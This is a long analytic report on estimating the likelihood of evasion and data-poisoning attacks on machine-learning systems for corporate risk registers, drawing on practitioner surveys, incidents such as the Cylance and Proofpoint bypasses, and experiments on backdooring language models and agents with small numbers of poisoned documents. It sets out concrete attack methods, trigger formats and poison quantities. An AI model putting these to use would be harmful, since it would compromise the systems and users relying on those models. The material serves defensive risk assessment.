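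The result matters for risk scoring because a company enters the same kind of estimate in the likelihood column of its risk register. If the online shop rated the poisoning of its review classifier as very unlikely, the risk would rank low, and the shop wouldn't pay anyone to examine the clicks that retrain the model. The dishonest seller's three hundred accounts would go unnoticed, and a year later the shop would rate poisoning as very unlikely again because it had no incidents on record.

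The survey supports the conclusion that organizations prepare more when they expect trouble or have already had some, which fits what CISOs told Moore and colleagues about how past attacks on their own firms guided their priorities. It doesn't prove that low estimates cause weak defenses. Weak defenses could instead cause low estimates, since a company with an incident response process is more likely to notice attacks. Knowledge could also explain both, because the 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning reported more measures (p = 0.0024) and rated the attacks as more relevant. The researchers tested roughly thirty pairs of variables, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Their measure of exposure also included botnets and data breaches, and the defenses they counted were general ones that don't make a model harder to fool.

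A low estimate can also be correct. Of the respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to them, 14 said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them. One organization trained its model on clinical studies that it ran itself. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) supports these respondents, suggesting that practitioners may worry little about these attacks because companies give outsiders little access to their models. Limited access is a good reason for the clinical organization to assign a low likelihood, but not for the shop, which trains its model on strangers' clicks.

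Five other respondents dismissed evasion for bad reasons. They pointed to their training data, for example to its high quality, but clean training data doesn't prevent evasion. A risk register that contains only the word "low" hides the difference between good and bad reasons. Its readers also need to see the reason for the estimate, such as who can submit inputs and who can change the training data.

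### Why data scientists rarely build defenses

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues tried to find out why companies build so few defenses. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork, for an average of 80 minutes. The job offer didn't mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people already interested in it. Nearly half of the participants hadn't heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had implemented a defense.

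Earlier studies had mostly blamed a lack of knowledge. Mink and colleagues found that the participants also had little incentive to learn. Machine learning changes too fast for anyone to follow all of it, so participants learned what their projects, employers and degrees required. The clients and managers who set the project requirements usually knew nothing about these attacks. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. One participant, a defense contractor, regularly saw attacks on models, but even this contractor's clients often didn't ask for protection, so the team had to insist on it.

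Participants also couldn't tell how vulnerable their systems were. Only one had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored for attacks afterward. They measured accuracy on ordinary data, which doesn't show how a model responds to someone trying to fool it. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model with any input. Such a test may catch obvious failures, but colleagues typing in odd values are unlikely to find the inputs an attacker can compute from the model's gradient. Another participant's team compared its current data with the previous month's. The comparison could reveal crude poisoning, although the team was looking for ordinary changes.

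Some participants who knew about the attacks misunderstood them. One, whose company let outsiders query its models, thought that only an intruder deep inside the company's servers could use adversarial examples. In fact, an attacker would need only the access that customers already had. Someone with this misunderstanding would base the likelihood of evasion on the likelihood of a break-in, and the estimate could be far too low.

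Defenses also competed with other goals for time and money. One participant estimated that adequate protection would require three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank wouldn't accept any loss of accuracy, because accuracy directly affected its income. A third thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could wreck the whole project. If so, a company needs a credible risk estimate before it will adopt a defense, and these data scientists couldn't provide one.

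The interviews can't show how common each obstacle is in the industry, and Mink and colleagues didn't try to measure that. Freelancers may also see less of a company's security staff than permanent employees do, so the study may exaggerate how isolated data scientists are.

### Newer studies

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and tested two teaching exercises on 15 students for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). They recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be no newer than those in Mink's study.

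The professionals with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks on models. Kakkad and colleagues tested security education and security work experience separately, and both correlations were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.017 and 0.035). They reported no correlation for a background in machine learning (p = 0.056 and 0.101), but 0.056 is barely above the threshold, and only two of the 12 professionals had not worked with machine learning. In Grosse and colleagues' larger sample, the 15 respondents from IT security companies also rated backdoors and evasion as more relevant than the other respondents did. People who have studied attackers seem more likely to take these attacks seriously, though people already worried about security may be more likely to study it.

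Poisoning was again the most common answer. Of the eight professionals who had used neural networks, five thought the most likely attack was to send the model large amounts of malicious data, and two chose altered inputs.

The students solved security puzzles. In one, they fed misleading sentences to a bakery's chatbot until it mistook one cookie for another product. Afterward, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated than before. Nine of the 15 had previously learned about attacks on websites from such puzzles, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way. The professionals and students answered largely different questions, so the study can't show which group worries more or understands the attacks better.

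Other recent work suggests that assessment is still difficult. In industry interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some participants felt that security was moving more slowly than the technology. One participant's company could test its own protections but had to trust its vendors, so it couldn't assure clients that its AI systems were secure. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) applies three methods of finding threats to a real case from a small or medium-sized company. It notes that little is known about whether practitioners accept such methods or how much work it takes to add them to existing routines.

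All these studies rely on what people chose to report, and the people who decline to take part may differ from those who agree. Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, hadn't encountered the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. The sample therefore probably overstates how much practitioners know. It also includes up to 35 academics with no industry experience. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) approached two large multinational companies, but both refused after internal risk assessments. They interviewed 15 people at smaller European firms instead. Large companies with incidents to hide may be missing from this research.

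### Who owns the risk

The shop could easily have nobody responsible for the risk to its review classifier. Data engineers collect the clicks, data scientists train the model on them, another team runs the model on the website, and the security team protects the servers. The seller's fake clicks enter through the data engineers' system, but the damage appears on the website, and the servers work normally throughout.

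Mink's participants described similar divisions. Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had gathered or checked the data, and several assumed it was safe because it came from inside the company. A data science manager at a bank expected the security team to be the first line of defense, although the two teams had never worked on a project together. Others thought protecting the model was the job of the IT department or the web developers. One said that "in the companies that I work, nobody cares about this".

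Many of the security staff whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure against these attacks. Companies that rented models tended to leave security to the provider. But some providers' disclosure policies exclude failures that result from expected model behavior, so a problem can pass from the data scientists to the security team to the provider without anyone taking responsibility for it.

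*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which seeks agreement by questioning experts repeatedly and showing them one another's answers. The consensus among its 272 experts was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One participant objected that even ordinary software vendors are hard to hold responsible. Another argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system, not the model, and that whoever deploys the model has to manage it. The objectors' view is more practical for a risk register, because a company can't make its supplier's staff accountable for an entry.

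Mink and colleagues recommend that companies clearly assign responsibility for these risks. A company can support a "champion", an enthusiast on the machine-learning team who promotes security among colleagues. Champions have been effective in ordinary software teams, but they may lack the expertise to build defenses, so the researchers also recommend a dedicated role for machine-learning security. If a company can't afford one, a member of the security team could learn enough about models to handle simple measures. Experts alone aren't enough, because other developers may then stop thinking about security. Managers also have to assign security tasks explicitly, or other assigned work will crowd them out.

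*SecMLOps* (2026) proposes security duties for every role in the process. The MLOps engineer, for example, coordinates the data scientists and engineers, manages deployment and monitors the running model. None of these studies tested which arrangement works best.

At the shop, the MLOps engineer would be a sensible owner for the review classifier's entry in the register, because this person can stop the weekly retraining when the clicks look suspicious. The security team could help recognize fake accounts, and the data engineers could discard clicks from new accounts. This would also discard honest votes and might make the classifier less accurate, so a manager responsible for the shop's sales would have to agree to it. Otherwise, the engineer would own the risk without being able to reduce it.

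## Evasion incidents and how they were recorded

Past incidents give a company a firmer basis than staff opinion for estimating the likelihood of evasion. Many evasion incidents have occurred, but the people who handled them usually recorded them as product flaws, spam or fraud, so a search for "evasion" finds very few. In 2019, researchers got past Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter. By then, criminals in Shanghai were already fooling a government facial recognition check for profit.

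### Cylance: malware disguised with text from a video game

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to judge whether a program is malicious. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber chose to study it because it relied almost entirely on AI and was easy to download. The download included the model, so they could examine it on their own machines.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Ashkenazy and Zini turned on detailed logging in Cylance's antivirus product and found that it scored every file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The score depended on about 7,000 features of the file, many based on strings, the pieces of text inside a program. Cylance also kept a short list of program families to treat as harmless, probably to prevent false alarms, including the video game Rocket League. Ashkenazy and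 Zini guessed that the model had learned to treat text from that game as a sign that a file was harmless. They added the game's strings to the end of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, and its score rose from −852 to 999.

The added text hid the ten most common malware families of May 2019 and 88.54% of a larger set of 384 malicious files. Ashkenazy said the analysis, bypass and write-up together took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The pair published the list of strings in September 2019, after which an attacker only had to paste it onto a file.

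CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives two success rates for the bypass, 50% from Cylance's own tests and another of about 85%. CERT/CC judged the attacker's effort to be low in either case.

Cylance released a repair on July 21, three days after the researchers went public. The repair added checks for tampering, adjusted the model so that a few features couldn't dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem. CERT/CC expected the repair to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It advised customers to add another layer of detection, for instance on the email server. In September, Skylight Cyber found that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

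Ashkenazy and Zini published the bypass without warning Cylance because they didn't consider it a software vulnerability, but Cylance called it one. CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note with no CVE identifier or severity rating. The form displays a blank rating as 0, which a hasty reader could mistake for harmless. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, directed users to the note and the patch. None of these accounts mentions a criminal using the bypass, so the case shows how easy evasion can be but not how often attackers try it.

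### Proofpoint: a filter that gave away its scores

Proofpoint Email Protection wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that readers normally don't see. Outsiders could get the scores when a customer's mail system returned a message sent to a nonexistent address and left the headers attached. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes how Will Pearce and Nick Landers used the scores to train a copy of the model and released the code. They presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference.

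Pearce and Landers used their copy of Proofpoint's email filter to find words that affected a message's score. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. They then wrote malicious emails that scored well on the real filter. This was a substitute-model attack, as defined in NIST's taxonomy, on a commercial product. The published accounts contain no success rate and no reports of loss.

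Proofpoint argued in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the danger was small. It said that the researchers had modeled an interim score the product didn't use directly to block spam, that most customers also ran a newer engine that adapted to each recipient, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers. Both measures take away the attacker's feedback without changing the model, and any administrator can apply them.

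This case did receive a CVE identifier. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a general category of programming error. Proofpoint rated its severity 3.7 out of 10, or Low. The rating includes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leak of the scores but not the malicious mail that the leak might let through. An administrator who read only the rating would think of a minor leak, and someone counting evasion attempts would have little reason to look under "Incorrect Comparison".

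### Shanghai: a face check fed with prepared video

A criminal group in Shanghai wanted to register shell companies to issue fake tax invoices. Registration on the government platform included a face check that required applicants to nod, blink or open their mouth to prove that a live person was present. The group bought strangers' portrait photographs and identity details for 30 yuan each (less than $5) and animated the photographs with an app. A modified phone then sent the video to the face check in place of its camera feed. One member said they charged 25 to 300 yuan per bypass and had also beaten the checks in payment, security and shopping apps, according to 兰's 2021 report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a Chinese state newspaper (*“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*).

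The invoices totaled more than 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. That sum combines the price and the tax on sales that never happened, so the lost tax must have been a fraction of it. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, instead states that two people "fraudulently collect[ed] $77 million". A company that copied this figure into its risk register as the cost of a failed face check would overstate the loss many times over.

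The newspapers don't report a fix. Experts quoted in the Xinhua report suggested that platforms refuse connections from phone emulators and that phone makers prevent software from taking over the camera. These controls protect the way input reaches the model, and they would stop this attack without any change to the model.

Prosecutors pursued the main scheme as false invoicing. The people who broke the face checks were charged with infringing citizens' personal information, according to the Shanghai newspaper report *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021). AVID classifies the same events as an adversarial example. That fits NIST's broad definition of evasion, but a specialist might call the camera trick an ordinary software problem. Crime statistics wouldn't list the case as an adversarial example or as evasion.

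### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Criminals still fool face checks, and courts continue to treat the cases as fraud. *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (2025), an opinion article in Correio Braziliense, discusses a Brazilian police operation against a gang that used deepfakes, simulated videos and realistic masks to get into about 3,000 accounts linked to the government portal gov.br. *Eight months' jail for beating facial recognition system* (2025), a statement by Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency, ICAC, describes how a construction foreman was jailed for fraud after falsifying attendance records worth more than HK$250,000 in wages. Analysts could disagree about whether to count the Hong Kong case as evasion, because the foreman had altered the workers' registered face images and the system may have compared faces correctly against the wrong pictures.

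In the best-documented recent case, Microsoft (2026) searched emails for prompt injections, which attackers can hide by writing them in characters that software can read but people can't see. The first search mostly found the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After researchers excluded those, the search found about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day.

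Most of them came from a phishing campaign that offered business loans. The senders put one invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that the word would reach a filter as "fun", an unfamiliar symbol and "ding" but look normal to the recipient. They weren't giving hidden instructions to an AI assistant. The campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million such messages each weekday in the early weeks, and largely dropped the trick after May 15.

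Microsoft says more than 99% of the messages were flagged by protections that didn't depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on sender and link reputation, so those protections missed fewer than about 24,000 messages a day even at the peak. Microsoft didn't publish a test of whether the character fooled any particular model. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the senders abused, tested its own moderation system and got the same verdicts with and without the character.

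Other email security companies have seen similar tricks. Cisco's research arm, Talos, monitored emails from March 2024 to July 2025 and found hidden irrelevant text far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. In one demonstration, a little hidden text made a small language model interpret a phishing email as an invitation to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such attacks since April 2026 in a single campaign that promised gift cards and rewards. All three companies describe these messages as phishing or spam, although the purpose of the hidden text is evasion.

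### Attackers prefer cheap tricks

None of the criminals above needed to compute gradients, which most research on adversarial examples relies on. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the logs of a working phishing detector to test whether this is true of attackers more generally.

A security company's detector used several image classifiers to recognize copied logos and login forms on web pages. It sent pages with uncertain results to a human analyst. In July 2022 it analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most frequently copied websites, and 9,174 had uncertain results. Two researchers went through these and stopped after finding 100 possible adversarial examples in the first 4,600. If the remaining pages were similar, the 9,174 included about 200 possible adversarial examples.

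The attackers altered the company name in 25 of the 100 phishing pages, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. On other pages, they stretched the logo or left it out, and some pages combined several tricks. One page asked for a "Passwrd", a misspelling that a person can easily read but a text-matching program may miss. Phishers have used methods like these, which require no knowledge of the model, for decades.

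Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't be certain how any page was made, since only the attacker knows. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which showed some of the same pages to users, repeats that caution. Pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have reached an analyst, so the log leaves out the most successful attacks, which could include some made with gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues' study is strong evidence that simple evasion is common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is absent.

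*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions with machine learning, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. A company therefore can't assume that criminals are unable to carry out an attack from the research literature just because there is no evidence of them using gradients.

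Apruzzese and colleagues also show that effort is hard to measure. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two specialists, used 320 queries and finished after 42 days. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Researchers often measure an attack's effort by the number of queries, which makes the winners' attack look easier even though it took more time and labor.

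The wording of a row in a risk register largely decides its likelihood score. A row for "adversarial examples computed against our email filter" might reasonably get a very low score, while "senders alter messages to get past our email filter" describes something that happens every working day. Both are evasion, but a company can estimate only the second from its own records.

### Incident databases as a source of frequencies

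Before studying the phishing logs, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 public reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. One month of one company's phishing logs then yielded 100 likely cases from half of the uncertain pages. Few people report something like a blurred logo to a public database, so its totals reflect what seemed newsworthy.

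MITRE runs a more specialized collection, ATLAS, which catalogs attack techniques against AI systems and includes case studies. It had 13 case studies when it opened in 2021 (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) and 33 in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), an increase of about five a year for the whole world. More recently, EC-Council, a security training organization, put the number at 57. Much of the growth comes from MITRE's own efforts to collect cases. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit more than 20 new case studies to a project with 16 partner companies that concentrated on AI agents and language models. An increase in the number of cases therefore doesn't mean that attacks have become more frequent.

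Many of the case studies aren't attacks by criminals. MITRE labels the Proofpoint case and the Cylance case (PromptRiskDB, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*) as exercises, and only the Shanghai fraud (PromptRiskDB, *Consumer Hardware*) as an incident. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a face-check case MITRE added in December 2025 came from testers at the biometrics company iProov, who had attacked a test environment. MITRE also rates each technique by the evidence behind it, starting with "feasible" for one that has worked only in research. A company can use these ratings to see whether a technique is more than a laboratory result, but it can't use ATLAS to work out how often attacks happen, because ATLAS doesn't count attempts over a known period against a known group of targets.

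The number of attempts also depends on the unit of counting. The 2026 loan campaign could be counted as one attempt, as more than a hundred (one per sender domain), or as many millions (one per message). A company has to choose the unit that matches its success rate, so if it uses Microsoft's figure of less than 1% per message, it must count messages. Methods for estimating a frequency from only a few events don't help if the events are recorded in someone else's spam statistics.

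### Do fraud and spam programs already cover evasion?

A security chief could reply that none of this matters much, because the company already has people who deal with spam, malware and fraud, whatever the attacker did to the model. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, similarly asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detection. Facebook's defenses, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, also support this view. Its content models are the last of four layers, after checks for automated behavior, fake accounts and unusual activity, so the other layers usually stop a spammer who fools only the image model.

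The email cases mostly support this. Proofpoint's customers could close the leak with a setting their mail administrators already controlled, and Microsoft's general protections caught nearly all of the loan messages. A separate evasion program would have added little for those customers and might have led them to count the same loss twice, as both phishing and evasion.

The reply works less well for Cylance, because the model that failed was all or a large part of the anti-malware program. A company that had replaced its older antivirus software with the product had no second layer, and CERT/CC's advice to add one would have been worth the expense. If malware had got in this way, staff would probably have recorded an infection and cleaned the machine. They would have had no particular reason to ask whether the same text could fool the detector again.

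In Shanghai, the existing program worked slowly and dealt with only part of the problem. The group had operated since 2018, but prosecutors did not announce the case until January 2021. Investigators traced the invoices to the people who had broken the face check. Charging them didn't stop others from using modified phones, which sellers openly offered online for 1,650 yuan. Whoever ran the face check needed to block prepared video, and tax investigators had no authority over that.

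Existing fraud and spam programs are therefore often a good place to manage the loss, but they tend not to record the cause. A company can fix this cheaply by keeping the losses in the fraud or spam row of its risk register and adding a field to each incident record for how the attacker got past the model. At the online shop, the mail administrator might enter "invisible characters" for one message and "sender not on the blocklist" for another. After a few months, the shop would have a count of how often each method got past its email filter, which it could use to decide whether to pay for cleaning up the text before the filter processes it.

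## Data poisoning: from laboratory results to a likelihood estimate

Evasion leaves traces in spam and fraud records, but a company that wants to estimate the likelihood of data poisoning has few incidents to count. The survey figure of 26% of organizations affected in a year is too unreliable to use, and Vectra AI, a security vendor, found no incidence figure in any analyst or survey source it checked for its guide *Data poisoning*. The remaining evidence comes from experiments, which have measured what it costs to get bad data into a training set and how much bad data is needed to affect a model, but not how likely an attack is.

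### The price of a small share of the web

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training on one downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the curators compiled the list. Meanwhile some domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the listed address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such datasets. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

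"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested whether people still downloaded images from the web addresses listed in public datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. This test assumed a $1,000 budget, because the attacker needed domains hosting images whose captions suited the attack.

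Carlini and colleagues found a similar weakness in Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot permanently keeps the bad version.

The researchers then looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset they found a single match, a domain that a speculator was using to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. So apparently nobody had used the attack, at least in these two datasets up to 2022, although it had been cheap and available for years.

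The proposed defense is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets now do this. However, a strict check would discard about 175 million pictures in LAION-400M that had changed within five months of its release, many presumably because websites had resized or replaced them.

### Why a large training set is no safeguard

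Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained the larger models on more text, as developers do in practice, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then random characters and word fragments.

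The poisoned models were meant to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were never enough to plant the behavior. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

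The pattern also held in smaller tests. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made hardly any difference.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 260 million tokens (the word pieces developers use to measure text). The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. The attacker's effort therefore doesn't grow with the training set, so having a large one is not a good reason for a low likelihood score. A larger training set may even be easier to poison, because it includes more pages that strangers can write to.

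Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, cautions against reading too much into this result. Attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their material into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

Others have since cited the number without its conditions. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. That is true of making a model produce gibberish, but other behaviors need very different amounts. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model. *SilentCall* (2026) covers backdoors that make agents, which are models that can operate other software, do so secretly. Hu, Hu and colleagues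 (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents from scratch and trained them to run an attacker's command.

| Study | What the researchers trained | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | An adapter | 23 | Backdoor worked over 90% of the time |
| Souly and colleagues | Language models from scratch | 250 | Gibberish after the trigger |
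| *SilentCall* | A fine-tuned agent | About 1,000 | Backdoor commonly took hold; never below 750 |
| Hu and colleagues | An agent from scratch, then clean further training | About 500,000 | With a rare trigger, command issued on 10.5% of prompts; with an ordinary one, 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | The same, with the rare trigger | 2,500 | Command issued on 1.4% of prompts |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rates for a single try are lower. Their "ordinary" trigger was a file path containing the name of the company that provides the model, which a victim's computer could supply without the attacker's help.

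The number of poisoned examples doesn't always decide whether an attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to be secretly fond of something, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every visible reference to the subject and trained other models on the rest, and those models picked up the preference. Using 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered. But adding clean data doesn't always weaken an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed on their own but produced a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples apparently helped the model learn that the trigger mattered.

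### What the experiments can't supply

An assessor can write the expected number of harmful poisonings in a year as a chain:

$$F = A \times p_{\text{in}} \times p_{\text{learn}} \times p_{\text{keep}} \times p_{\text{miss}}$$

Here $A$ is the attempt frequency, $p_{\text{in}}$ the chance that the poison reaches the training set, $p_{\text{learn}}$ the chance that the model learns the behavior, $p_{\text{keep}}$ the chance that the behavior survives later training, and $p_{\text{miss}}$ the chance that nobody notices the behavior before it does harm. Souly and colleagues measured $p_{\text{learn}}$ for a few simple behaviors, but the other terms are harder to measure.

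There is now one careful estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a comment posted on a random web page is to end up in a language model's training data. About 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive had comments, 71.9% of simulated comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages.

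By the same figures, an attacker who first picked out pages with comments would need only about 6,300. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than Souly's documents, so 250 might not be enough. Developers also increasingly have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. The researchers never posted on real websites, and they tested only one developer's filters.

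Evidence on $p_{\text{keep}}$ conflicts. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their backdoor that switched the language to German faded slowly with continued training on clean data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another. In their largest model, the poisoning raised the rate of favoring that brand from 52.5% to 71.5%, but clean fine-tuning shrank the gap to less than three points. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training almost undamaged, and larger models kept it better. They suspect that their documents worked because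 they stated the false rule as a fact, and later training did nothing to correct it. A preference and a fixed command may differ in how well they last, so an assessor can't assume that later training will or won't clean a model.

The victim would probably not detect the poisoning with ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. According to AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025), models trained on data with 0.001% medical misinformation were more likely to repeat harmful errors, but did as well as clean models on medical benchmarks.

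The remaining term is $A$, the attempt frequency, which nobody knows. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project to feed bad data to AI companies' web crawlers. According to Red Hot Cyber, it involved five people and drew largely on the 250-document study. Someone planting a backdoor would keep quiet, though, so counting public campaigns doesn't give $A$. If an assessor can't choose between one attempt a year and one in a thousand years, $F$ is uncertain by a factor of a thousand even when every other term is exact.

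A company can usually establish who is able to change the data its models learn from. Who has that access depends mostly on how the company gets its models.

### Training a model on the company's own data

At the online shop, poisoned data would arrive through customers' clicks. The closest experiment, in *Rapid Poison* (2026), concerns a safety filter that its operator keeps updating with reports of new attacks. Poisoning 1% of the samples for one type of attack made the filter reject nearly all harmless questions written in a chosen format.

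The shop is also the only one of the three organizations that can estimate $A$ from its own records. If it logs which account supplied each label, it can count the groups of new accounts that vote together on one seller's reviews, including any that staff have recorded as fraud.

Held-out data, meaning examples kept apart from training, can reveal the damage if staff label them and outsiders can't alter them. A single accuracy figure can still hide it. Suppose the test set has 10,000 reviews, and the poisoned model gets all 20 of the dishonest seller's reviews wrong. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, which looks like normal weekly variation, but the errors are obvious when accuracy is broken down by seller.

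This shop has the most control over its training data. It can limit how many votes one account contributes, record where each label came from, and keep last month's model and data so it can restore them. If it also uses public datasets, it can check files against published hashes. A likelihood of "high" would be reasonable until the shop does some of this, because dishonest sellers have a motive and nothing prevents them from poisoning the data.

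### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

An insurer might download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, and fine-tune it to draft claims letters. Poison could come from the model, an adapter or a public dataset used for the fine-tuning. In the Microsoft security article *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and saved models can lead to an attacker running code on the victim's machine. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. That figure doesn't include the cost of getting companies to download the model.

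File verification is the obvious first step, but a matching hash shows only that the insurer has the same file as everyone else who downloaded it from that publisher. The hash still matches if the publisher poisoned the model or unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Malware scanners have a similar limit. Vectra AI mentions that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending repository on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. A scanner can find malicious code in a repository, but a backdoor in the model's parameters is hard to detect this way because it consists only of numbers among billions of others.

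Inspecting the fine-tuning data helps against crude poisoning. Draganov and colleagues' filters caught all of a standard backdoor dataset, but none flagged more than 6% of the team's own poisoned answers, even when given an exact description of the attack. Given Clarke and colleagues' result, reviewing examples one at a time can also understate what a model will learn from the whole set.

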